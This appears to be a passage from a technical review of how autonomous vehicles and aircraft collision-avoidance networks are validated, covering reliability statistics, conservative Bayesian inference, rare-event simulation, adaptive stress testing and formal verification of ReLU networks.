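Butler and Finelli extrapolated failure rates from an earlier experiment on six programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs at the first recorded stage and on 0.077% after five more fixes. On the fitted curve, each fix divides the failure probability by about four. The curve reaches the required 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input after 23 fixes, but testers would have to wait about 340,000 years for the 23rd bug to cause a failure. For the other programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Extrapolation therefore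 saves very little testing even if the trend continues, and nobody can collect data at such low failure rates to check that it does.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why progress slows. Developers find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining faults are harder to find and each fix improves reliability less. In tests of a military-style command and control system, by the 40th failure the testers had run the software for 22 times its estimated average time to failure. By the 130th failure, the ratio was 70. In some large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

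### What a clean record predicts

A confidence level describes how often a test procedure would mislead its users, not the probability that a particular controller is safe. Calculating that probability requires Bayes' theorem and a prior, which describes how plausible each failure rate was before the test.

Littlewood and Strigini start with an observer who knows nothing about a system's failure rate λ and treats every value as equally plausible. A system with rate λ survives t hours with probability e^(−λt). After t hours without failure, the observer multiplies the flat prior by this probability and rescales to get the updated distribution te^(−λt), which makes low rates more plausible than high ones. Averaging e^(−λs), the probability of surviving another s hours, over this distribution gives t/(t + s).

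If s equals t, this is one half, so a system that has run for t hours without failure has an even chance of running for another t. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of surviving a further 10-hour flight is 99%, the chance of surviving another 1,000 hours is 50%, and the chance of surviving another million is 0.1%. An observer must see a billion failure-free hours before giving the system an even chance of surviving a billion more.

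Littlewood and Strigini concede that total ignorance is an unrealistic starting point, so they also ask what an observer would need to believe before a test to reach the required confidence after it. In one of their examples, the requirement is an even chance of surviving a million hours, and the system runs for 1,000 hours without failing. To reach 50% after the test, the observer must already put the chance at 45.8% before it, so the test adds only 4.2 percentage points.

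A developer's track record could justify a strong prior, but not easily. If n earlier products built with the same method all met the requirement, and the observer began with no opinion about the method, the next product will meet it with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five successes out of five give 86%. Even this is generous, because a new product always differs somewhat from the earlier ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

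In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found the basic message of their earlier paper still valid. Cheaper computers had made much longer tests possible on emulators, but this left doubt about whether the emulator and the program that judges its outputs were correct. They said that the limit on what anyone can claim for software depends on the system and the testing budget, and that they had not set a fixed limit such as 10⁻⁴, contrary to others' reports. They also objected to people citing them to defend the aircraft software standard by arguing that nobody could demonstrate 10⁻⁹ anyway. If they rewrote the paper, they would put more weight on confidence, including the probability that a program has no faults.

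### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few experts can state a whole prior distribution, and choosing one for mathematical convenience may add unintended optimism. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the few beliefs they can defend. The calculation then uses the test results to update every prior consistent with those beliefs, and gives the most pessimistic answer.

In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an assessor is 99% confident that a system fails at most once in 2,000 demands and makes no other claim about its failure rate. Before any test, the most pessimistic prior consistent with this belief gives a 1% chance that the system always fails and a 99% chance that it fails exactly once in 2,000 demands. The assessor must then assume a 1.05% chance of failure on the next demand. Fifty demands without failure rule out a system that always fails. The most pessimistic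 prior now assigns the 1% to a system that fails about once in 50 demands, which is unreliable but could still have passed the tests. The chance of failure on the next demand drops to 0.057%.

After that, more testing hardly helps. The assumed probability never falls below one in 2,000, however many demands the system handles, because the assessor has not said that anything better is possible.

This changes if the assessor's 99% includes some probability that the system has no faults and so never fails. The worst prior then puts some probability on a failure rate of zero, some on a rate between zero and one in 2,000, and the remaining 1% above one in 2,000. Bishop and colleagues set the middle rate at one in 2,000, but after long tests a lower rate gives a worse result, because a system that failed once in 2,000 demands would probably have failed during testing. The table therefore uses whichever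 middle rate gives the worst result.

| Prior probability of no faults | Assumed failure probability after 1,000 clean demands | After 10,000 clean demands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 9,100 |
| 50% | 1 in 5,300 | 1 in 36,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 31,000 | 1 in 279,000 |

Confidence that a system has no faults greatly lowers the failure probability an assessor infers from failure-free testing, but the estimate will be much too low if the system does have faults. Suppose it fails on average once in 10,000 demands. It then has a 37% chance of handling 10,000 demands without a failure. If it did, an assessor who began 50% sure that it had no faults would estimate a failure probability 3.6 times too low, and for one who began 90% sure, the estimate would be 28 times too low. The calculation makes conservative assumptions only about what the assessor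 did not specify, so it does not correct for a mistaken belief that the system has no faults.

Bishop and colleagues think an expert could reasonably hold such a belief about a very simple system with a formal proof of correctness. The same belief seems hard to justify for a network that drives from camera images, so the top row of the table is probably the right one to use for an end-to-end controller.

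Conservative inference can also require much more testing than other methods. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies it to Kalra and Paddock's problem and supposes that 43 people die during the test drive. In that case, conservative inference needs 10 to 20 times as many miles as the alternatives to support the same claim about the death rate at 95% confidence.

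### Dependent tests, coarse records and chosen scenarios

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general solution for test records with and without failures. The solution assumes that outcomes are independent, and they cite earlier results in which small departures from independence significantly affected the conclusions. They also stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular question. The most pessimistic prior for the next demand is not the most pessimistic for the next thousand, so an assessor cannot get a bound for a thousand demands by raising the bound for one demand to the thousandth power.

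Records can also lack detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger. If the log contains only the number of failures and not their type, an assessor who tries to use the data cautiously may still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

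The type is hard to determine. When the monitor brakes and no collision follows, the braking may still have been unnecessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, usually in simulation, and the result depends on how they model the other drivers.

Most car developers prefer to test chosen scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, because ordinary miles are mostly uneventful. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that such tests can still yield a failure probability if the tester knows how often each kind of scenario occurs. For example, if a car fails 1% of its tests in a scenario that makes up one in 100,000 of the scenarios it meets in service, that scenario adds 10⁻⁷ to the car's probability of failure per scenario met. Without these frequencies, a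 tester who covers every scenario on a list still does not know the remaining risk.

Testing chosen scenarios can also miss the faults that matter most. Fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years may improve safety more than fixing many that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years, and random driving tends to find the more frequent kind. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither approach is better in all conditions.

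No one has found a full substitute for driving on real roads either. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ways of reducing the mileage needed under ISO 21448, a standard for hazards caused by the limits of a driving function rather than by a broken part. Several were promising, but all had gaps or other substantial shortcomings.

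### New conditions and new weights

A failure-free record applies to one controller in one operating domain, and developers keep changing both. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much evidence a record provides when only the conditions change. In its example, a car drives in the same city in winter and then in summer. Difficult situations make up 14% of the winter scenarios and 9% of the summer ones, so the assessor is 90% confident that the car is at least as safe in summer. The assessor is also 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000.

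After 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter data, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this confidence to about 89.9%, roughly as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving raises it by less and less.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, and retraining is a harder case than editing code. When a programmer changes one line, reviewers can at least check which functions use it. Retraining may change every weight in a network, including those behind its behaviour in situations the developers did not mean to touch. Littlewood and Strigini warned that even an ordinary bug fix, if bad, can do harm with no upper limit. They saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time without the fix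 causing a failure.

Conservative inference can be used to estimate how much of the old network's test evidence still counts after retraining. Suppose that long testing has established that the old network fails at most once in a million demands, and that the developer is 99% sure that retraining has made it no worse. In the remaining 1% of cases, the new network may have a serious fault of unknown frequency. Before any new tests, this possibility contributes up to 1% to the failure probability, however long the old record is. After about 3,700 new demands without a failure, the contribution falls to at most one in a million, and the total to at most about two in a million. If the developer is only 90% sure, reaching the same contribution takes about ten times as many new demands without a failure.

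A few thousand new tests are far fewer than the three million that the rule of three would require from scratch, but the reduction comes entirely from the 99% figure, which someone has to justify. To reach 99% by the track-record formula, a developer who began with no opinion would need 98 successive updates that made nothing worse, and checking each of those updates also takes testing.

### Guaranteed bounds for trained controllers

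Machine learning researchers have developed methods that guarantee a bound on a trained controller's error rate, however complicated the network is. Conformal prediction, the scenario approach and PAC-Bayes bounds are the best known. All of these methods rely on samples and are closely related to the rule of three.

Conformal prediction ranks a new result against recorded ones. Suppose a developer records 999 drives with a trained braking network and notes the smallest gap to the car ahead in each. If the next drive comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000 drives, so the chance that its smallest gap is smaller than all the others is at most one in 1,000, or 1/(N + 1) for N recorded drives. Developers can also rank the errors of a vision stage and make the car keep enough extra distance to cover all but a chosen share of them. The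 guarantee is an average over all the sets of recorded drives that the developer might have collected. A bound that holds with 95% confidence for the set actually collected is about 3/N instead of 1/(N + 1).

The scenario approach comes from optimisation theory and is largely unrelated to the scenario tests above. An engineer draws N random conditions, such as combinations of road grip and load, and chooses the controller settings that perform best while staying safe in all N. Because the settings were tuned to these conditions, the safe result is weaker evidence than a fresh test. If the optimisation problem is convex, which roughly means that it has no misleading local optima, how much weaker depends only on the number of settings. At 95% confidence, the bound on the failure probability is the familiar 3/N with one setting and about 15.7/N with ten. This version does not cover neural network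 training, which is not a convex problem. Extensions of the approach count how many of the sampled conditions affected the result.

PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct") bounds apply to neural networks, and the developer can use the same data for training and for the guarantee. Before seeing the data, the developer fixes a probability distribution P over possible weights. Training produces a second distribution Q, from which the controller draws its weights. If no failures occur in N sampled environments, then with confidence 1 − δ the failure probability is at most about (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/δ))/N. The term KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from P. With 10,000 environments, 95% confidence and a divergence of 50, the bound is 0.58%. A failure-free test on 10,000 new environments would give a bound of 0.03%. Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues have used PAC-Bayes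 bounds to train obstacle-avoidance controllers for a small drone, treating each arrangement of obstacles as one environment.

P serves as a prior here, but a poor choice of P does less damage than in Bayesian inference. A poor choice makes the divergence large and the bound loose, but the bound remains valid.

The next table gives the number of clean samples that each method needs. Except in the conformal row, the confidence is 95%.

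| Method | For a bound of 1 in 1,000 | For a bound of 1 in a billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conformal prediction, average guarantee | 999 | 1 billion |
| Fresh test, rule of three | 3,000 | 3 billion |
| Scenario approach, ten settings | 15,700 | 15.7 billion |
| PAC-Bayes, divergence of 50 | 59,000 | 66 billion |

N failure-free trials alone cannot show that a controller's failure rate is far below 1/N, whatever formula is used. A controller that fails once in N trials on average has about a 37% chance of passing all N, so testers cannot reliably distinguish it from a perfect one by its record. Showing a much lower failure rate requires other knowledge, such as the equations of the machine or the structure of the network.

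These guarantees also hold only for the distribution that supplied the samples. If a network always fails behind pale trailers in low sun, and these conditions occur on one sampled drive in 10,000 but on one real drive in 1,000, they will cause failures ten times as often in service as in the tests. The controller can cause such a shift itself. A car that keeps a larger distance because of a conformal margin will encounter different situations from those in the recorded drives. If d is the largest difference between the samples and service in the probability of any set of situations, the bound can worsen by as much as d. To claim 10⁻⁹ on this basis, a tester must know the operational profile to within about a billionth.

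## Simulation and the search for rare failures

A simulator computes how the vehicle moves, what other road users do and what the sensors measure, while the controller under test drives as it would on a road. Nobody gets hurt in a simulated crash, and a developer can run thousands of simulations at once. Developers use simulators to find failures so they can fix them, and also to estimate how often failures will happen in service, which requires a much better simulator.

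### Why random simulation is too slow

In plain Monte Carlo simulation, testers draw situations at random from the operational profile and count the failures. If each run fails with probability p, N runs produce about Np failures, and the estimate of p has a relative standard error of about 1/√(Np). Reducing this error to 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, which means about 100 million runs if p is one in a million and 100 billion if p is one in a billion.

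Realistic simulators are also slow. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,000 simulated runs of a self-driving truck took 26 hours on a cloud computer that cost $1.20 an hour. At that speed, 100 million runs would take 150 years of computing time and cost about $1.6 million. A large company could afford this and rent many computers to finish sooner, but it would get only one estimate, for one manoeuvre and one version of the software. The same estimate for a one-in-a-billion event would cost about $1.6 billion.

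### Importance sampling

Testers can make dangerous situations common in the simulator and then correct for having done so. This is called importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in real use and q(x) its probability in the simulator. The estimate is

P(failure) ≈ (1/N) Σ I(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it does not. The ratio p/q is the weight of the run.

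Suppose that a lorry drops part of its load in front of the car on one drive in 10,000, and that the controller crashes in 1% of these cases, so it crashes this way on one drive in a million. The tester makes the load fall in half of all simulated drives, and corrects for this by giving each of those drives a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 20,000 drives, the load falls about 10,000 times and the car crashes about 100 times. The estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.0002/20,000, or one in a million, with a standard error of about 10%. Plain simulation would need about 100 million drives for the same accuracy.

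This works because the tester knew which drives to oversample. Suppose the controller also crashes on one ordinary drive in a million for an unrelated reason, making the true total two in a million. The sample includes only about 10,000 ordinary drives, so there is a 1% chance that it contains such a crash. In the other 99% of cases, the estimate is half the true value, yet the calculated error is still only 10%. In the remaining 1%, a single crash with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 100 in a million. The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average to the true value over all possible samples, but a tester gets only one sample.

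Programs that choose q automatically have the same problem. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) examines a two-variable example in which failures occur in three separate regions. Methods that adjusted q step by step easily missed the third region and gave a biased failure probability. A q that keeps sending some samples far from the known failures did better. The error was visible only because the example took so little computation that it could be checked with 100 million plain runs.

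*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with an error bound that holds for a finite number of samples. Such bounds can be very loose. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard way to derive them, gives a margin of about two percentage points for the 20,000 drives above, because a single drive can have a weight of 2. A margin that wide is useless for an event with a probability of one in a million.

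### Training the surrounding traffic

In a traffic simulation, every nearby car chooses a manoeuvre several times a second, so nobody can write down a good q by hand. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose q. Most of the cars around the tested vehicle behave as in recorded traffic, but at selected moments the network raises the probability that one car does something dangerous, such as cutting in.

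Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at a simpler version of this task, because nearly all moments in traffic contain no information about crashes. Dense reinforcement learning trains only on moments with some risk of a crash in the next second or so. In the two-lane test, this removed 99.8% of time steps. The table shows how many runs it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence.

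| Test | Plain simulation | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-lane highway, 400 m per run | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km per run | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway track, virtual traffic | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban track, virtual traffic | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

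In the first test, the car crashed in 0.32% of runs with the trained traffic and in 0.000016% of runs with normal traffic, so each crash with the trained traffic counted, on average, as about one twenty-thousandth of a crash. After this reweighting, the two estimates of the crash rate agreed. The comparison was imprecise, though, because the 234 million runs with normal traffic contained only about 37 crashes.

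Feng and colleagues also tried collecting the training data with the network they were training. The crash rate rose during training, which looked like progress, but the final estimate was too low. They avoided this by collecting the data with a fixed, more general policy. Their tests varied the other vehicles and the road layout, but left out weather and other conditions that would affect a camera.

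### Splitting

Splitting methods break a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes the best-known version, subset simulation, as a sequence of nested events that ends in the failure. Suppose the gap to the car ahead falls below 20 metres on one drive in ten, and below 12 metres on one in ten of those drives. If there are six such stages and the last is a collision, the probability of a collision is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

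The tester first runs random drives and keeps those in which the gap fell below 20 metres. The tester then makes small random changes to these to produce new drives, keeps the ones in which the gap still falls below 20 metres, and counts how many get below 12 metres. Each stage only has to estimate a probability of about one in ten. If all the drives were independent, 5,400 per stage, or about 32,000 in total, would reduce the error to 10%. More are needed in practice because the drives are altered copies of one another.

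Reaching each stage of the search has to make the failure more likely. A small gap between vehicles in ordinary traffic doesn't make a lorry more likely to drop its load, and 5,400 random drives have only about a 40% chance of including a dropped load. The search may therefore concentrate on tailgating and miss dropped loads. *From Research to Practice* (2026) reports that practitioners in the driving industry said they already used similar techniques, but that scenarios with very many variables were a key difficulty.

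### Adaptive stress testing

A developer who wants to fix a controller needs examples of failures more than an estimate of their rate. Almost any car will crash if an oncoming vehicle swerves into its lane at the last moment, so the useful examples are the likely ones. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) uses reinforcement learning to look for the most likely path to a failure. At each step, the search program chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a manoeuvre by another vehicle, and receives the logarithm of its probability as a score. A run that ends in failure gets a bonus, and any other run gets a penalty equal to the distance by which it missed failure.

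Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each score −6.9 in total, while a single one-in-a-million disturbance scores −13.8, so the program ranks the three mild disturbances higher if both cases lead to a crash. The program does not need access to the controller's internals.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a family of systems that warn pilots of an imminent collision and tell them how to avoid it. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that ACAS X bases its advice on a large table of costs computed by an optimisation program. Engineers wrote the behaviour of the older system, TCAS, rule by rule. Researchers have since compressed the ACAS X table into neural networks and proved some properties of them. Lee and colleagues generated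 their simulated encounters from a statistical model of nine months of US radar tracks. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

In a simulation of 75 million encounters, ACAS X had 17% fewer near collisions than TCAS. Adaptive stress testing searched 100 two-aircraft encounters and found a near collision in 18 of them, while random simulation with the same computing time found none. It also found near collisions in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In some of these, the aircraft had sent each other conflicting messages about which should climb, and all three then received the same instruction. The developers knew of this fault and were working on it.

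The program chose the pilots' manoeuvres to cause failures, so the 18% figure is not a failure rate. Such searches can still help compare systems. Lee and colleagues looked for encounters in which one system failed and the other did not. Using the same number of searches for each case, they found 28 paths in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only TCAS did.

Warner and colleagues tested whether these methods still work on a commercial product, the planning software of a self-driving truck. In the test, a vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while the search program adds errors to the truck's measurement of that vehicle's position. In 2,000 random runs, the truck never hit the vehicle. After 1,000 training runs, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 95% of 300 further runs. Diffusion-based failure sampling trains a generative model on the error sequences that bring the truck closest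 to the other vehicle, draws new sequences from the model and repeats the process. After the same amount of training, it caused nine collisions in 300 runs. In five of the nine, the truck could still have braked in time.

The second method's collisions were far more plausible. Their average natural log-probability was −1,491, compared with −2,870 for collisions from adaptive stress testing, so a typical collision from adaptive stress testing was less likely by a factor of around 10⁶⁰⁰. Such a collision will never happen if sensor noise behaves as assumed. But the noise model assumes that errors at successive moments are unrelated, while a misaligned radar makes the same error every time. A real truck could therefore produce a long run of similar errors, even though this is almost impossible under the model.

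### What a search can prove

If a search finds a collision, the developer can replay it, check whether the inputs could occur in reality, and repeat it on a test track. If the collision recurs there, the failure is real, even if the rest of the simulation was crude. Without this check, a long list of failures may mean little. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) warns that forcing other vehicles into extreme behaviour, without regard for what the tested car could possibly handle, gives "highly erroneous results". It also describes a set of scenarios in which only four were distinct and 48 others differed from them only in irrelevant objects.

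A search that finds no failures is weak evidence that none exist. In the 82 two-aircraft encounters where adaptive stress testing found no near collision, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible or the program had missed one.

The simulator's assumptions may also rule out the failure. In these experiments, simulated pilots always obeyed the system after a delay of a few seconds. In 2002, the pilots of an aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, followed air traffic control instead of TCAS and collided with another aircraft. A simulation in which pilots always obey could never have produced that accident. In earlier simulations, TCAS reduced the risk of collision by an estimated factor of 62 when both aircraft had it and their pilots responded, and by a factor of about 8 when only one aircraft had it.

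### Simulators that generate camera images

An end-to-end controller needs camera images, and conventional computer graphics may not look enough like a real street. Newer simulators learn from recordings. Some reconstruct a street in three dimensions and render it from new positions. Others use a world model, a generative network that predicts the next images from the previous ones and the car's actions.

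*Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested the realism of reconstructed streets with three end-to-end controllers. The results were reassuring when the controllers only made plans, but they differed when the controllers also steered. Checking image quality along the recorded path therefore doesn't establish how a controller will perform once its own mistakes take it off that path.

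*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) reports two checks on a world model. In the first, the simulated car followed the recorded human driver's path and got through all 90 test events, so the simulation caused no failures in them. By the rule of three, it could still cause failures in up to about 3% of such events. In the second, the driving software planned once from real images and once from the simulator's versions of them. The median difference between the planned positions four seconds ahead was 0.15 metres, and the decision to go or stop agreed on 99.0% of images. This is good enough to compare designs, but at ten images a second, 1% disagreement means one changed decision every ten seconds on average. The other road users also followed their recorded paths, so they could not react to the car.

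Developers can also check whether a simulator ranks controllers correctly. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes tests of six versions of a driving model in a learned simulator and in real vehicles. The rankings were similar, with correlations of −0.88 for dangerous lane changes and −0.84 for late braking. The correlations are presumably negative because higher simulator scores go with fewer incidents on the road. With only six versions, the 95% interval for the strength of the first correlation runs from about 0.24 to 0.99. Even a simulator that ranks controllers perfectly can get every failure rate wrong by a factor of ten.

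Many simulators have not been checked against controlled road tests. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark with digital copies of real junctions, had not yet been compared with real driving in this way. The paper points out that traffic at a real junction never repeats exactly, and that staging it could endanger other people.

### Measuring the gap in failure rates

Zhao and colleagues divide the gap between a simulated and a real failure rate into three parts. More simulation runs reduce the random error in the simulated sample, and more driving reduces the random error in the road sample. The third part is the simulator's bias, which only a better simulator can reduce.

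In their example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The tester wants 95% confidence that the two rates differ by no more than two percentage points, but gets only 83%. Doubling the simulated runs raises this to 91%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 500 road scenarios, so more simulation cannot reduce it. After the developers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs, which just meets the 95% requirement.

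The tester then runs 50,000 simulated scenarios and gets a rate of 2.83%, give or take 0.15 points. That margin covers only the simulation's random error. With the accepted gap of two points between the simulated and real rates, the real rate could be between about 0.8% and 4.8%.

The comparison is almost uninformative about rare failures, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. If neither sample contains a crash, both estimates are zero, but 500 road scenarios without a crash are still consistent with a crash rate of up to 0.6%. Confidence in the simulator has to come from other evidence, such as tests of its physical models. The developers of ACAS X flew 279 scripted encounters and used the data to correct and validate their simulation tools. According to Katz and colleagues, nine months of flights in normal operations still revealed that the traffic alerts and the tracking of other aircraft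 needed changes.

### An error in the assumed frequency

Like tests of chosen scenarios, even a simulator with perfect physics and images needs the right operational profile. The next table adds up the contributions of three situations for the controller that sometimes hits a dropped load. The last column shows the result if loads actually fall on one drive in 2,000 instead of one in 10,000.

| Situation | Assumed share of drives | Failure probability in the situation | Failures per million drives | If loads fall five times as often |
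| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary driving | 99% | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Heavy rain | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Dropped load | 0.01% | 1 in 100 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Total | | | 1.2 | 5.2 |

The true rate is 4.3 times the estimate, even though the simulator modeled every crash correctly. More runs would not reveal the error. In importance sampling, the weight of every crash involving a dropped load is proportional to the assumed frequency of dropped loads, so each of these weights is one-fifth of the correct value. If the testers had never thought of dropped loads, they would have reported 0.2 failures per million drives.

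The frequency of dropped loads has to come from drives on real roads. Measuring a frequency of one in 10,000 drives to within 10% requires about 100 dropped loads, and so about a million recorded drives, compared with the 100 million needed to measure the crash rate directly.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose collecting such data in shadow mode, in which a trained component runs in a real car without influencing it. They estimate failure separately for each combination of conditions, such as rain at night, and weight each estimate by how often that combination seems to occur. For a network that detects people in street images, they found that a single pooled failure rate hid both the conditions where the network performed poorly and those with too little data. Their method assumes that the failure probability is roughly constant within each combination, so a rare hazard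 such as a dropped load on a dry afternoon would still be averaged in with ordinary dry afternoons.

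## Proofs about the network alone

Simulation can't show that no failures exist, because some inputs always remain untested. A proof can cover every input in a region by establishing a statement of the form "for every input x in the region B, the output N(x) satisfies this condition". Such proofs are possible because a network with fixed weights is a mathematical function. Most of the networks discussed here consist of additions, multiplications and the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

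A proof like this needs no operational profile, but someone has to write down the region and the condition, which is much easier for some networks than for others.

### A property of the ACAS Xu networks

The standard example is ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft on turns. Its original form is a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies a prototype that replaces the table with 45 networks totalling less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

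Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers and about 13,000 weights. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (ρ), the direction to it (θ), its heading relative to one's own (ψ), and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

One of the ten properties that researchers check is that if the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching, the network never advises "clear of conflict". The region B for this property contains all inputs with

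- 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800 feet,
- −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 radians,
- ψ ≥ 3.10 radians (π would be exactly head-on),
- own speed of at least 980 feet per second and the other aircraft's speed of at least 960.

The condition is that for every x in B,

y_clear(x) > min(y_weak left(x), y_weak right(x), y_strong left(x), y_strong right(x)).

If F(x) is the left side minus the right side, the property becomes F(x) > 0 for all x in a box, the form Li and colleagues use. The property concerns one piece of advice at one moment, so showing that aircraft following the advice stay apart also requires a model of how they fly.

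Katz and colleagues proved this property for all 42 networks on which they tested it. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. It was false for 35 networks. These failures were later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the error was in the specification. A third property failed because one network disagreed with the table, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to fix it.

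### Interval bounds by hand

Consider a tiny network that limits a brake command. Its input x is the braking demand, where 1 means full braking, and it has two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x − 1), y = h₁ − h₂.

The output y is 0 when x is negative, equals x when x is between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 when x is above 1. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.1 for x from −1 to 3.

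The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which carries a lower and an upper limit through each step of the calculation. Since x lies in [−1, 3], h₁ lies in [0, 3]. Since x − 1 lies in [−2, 2], h₂ lies in [0, 2]. The output therefore lies between 0 − 2 = −2 and 3 − 0 = 3.

This is correct but useless here, because the true range is [0, 1]. The output could reach the upper limit of 3 only if h₁ were 3, which requires x = 3, and h₂ were 0, which requires x ≤ 1. The method ignores that both units depend on the same x.

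The engineer can tighten the bound by splitting the region. For x in [−1, 1], h₁ lies in [0, 1] and h₂ is 0, so y lies in [0, 1] and this half needs no further splitting. For x in [1, 3], the method gives [−1, 3], so the upper bound is still 3. A piece of width w to the right of 1 gives an upper bound of 1 + w. The engineer therefore has to cut [1, 3] into 20 pieces of width 0.1, for 21 pieces in total. Although y never exceeds 1, no finite number of pieces would prove this.

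Twenty-one pieces are quick to check, but the number of pieces grows rapidly with the number of inputs. Cutting each of five inputs into 20 parts gives 3.2 million boxes.

### Linear bounds

Li and colleagues define a linear relaxation as a pair of linear functions, one below and one above the true function everywhere in the box. Because these bounds are functions of x, they keep track of the dependence on x.

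If a ReLU's input z ranges from l to u and doesn't change sign, the ReLU is already linear and nothing is lost. If l is negative and u is positive, the upper line joins the two ends of the graph, and the lower line can have any slope α from 0 to 1:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In the brake network, the upper line for h₁ is 0.75(x + 1). The network subtracts h₂, so an upper bound on y needs a lower line for h₂, which is α(x − 1). Together they give

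y ≤ 0.75(x + 1) − α(x − 1).

With slope α = 0.75, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 1.5 everywhere. With α = 0 the bound rises to 3 at x = 3, and with α = 1 it rises to 2 at x = −1. CROWN computes such bounds for a whole network, and a refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes to make the bounds as tight as it can.

A bound of 1.5 still doesn't prove that y stays below 1.1, but now a single split at x = 1 is enough. To the left, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most (x + 1)/2, so y is at most 1. To the right, neither ReLU's input changes sign, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

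| Method | Pieces | Proved upper limit on y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intervals | 1 | 3 |
| Intervals | 21 | 1.1 |
| Linear bounds, best slope | 1 | 1.5 |
| Linear bounds | 2 | 1 (exact) |

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound automates this procedure by repeatedly splitting every part of the region whose bound is still too loose. Verifiers usually also search for a counterexample, an input that violates the condition, since one is enough to disprove it.

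A program can split the range of an input, as above, or split on a hidden unit by treating positive and negative inputs to its ReLU as separate cases. Splitting on units makes more sense for networks with thousands of inputs. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, does both. The β stands for extra variables that add the conditions from unit splits to the linear bounds. According to Li and colleagues, the tool can process tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor.

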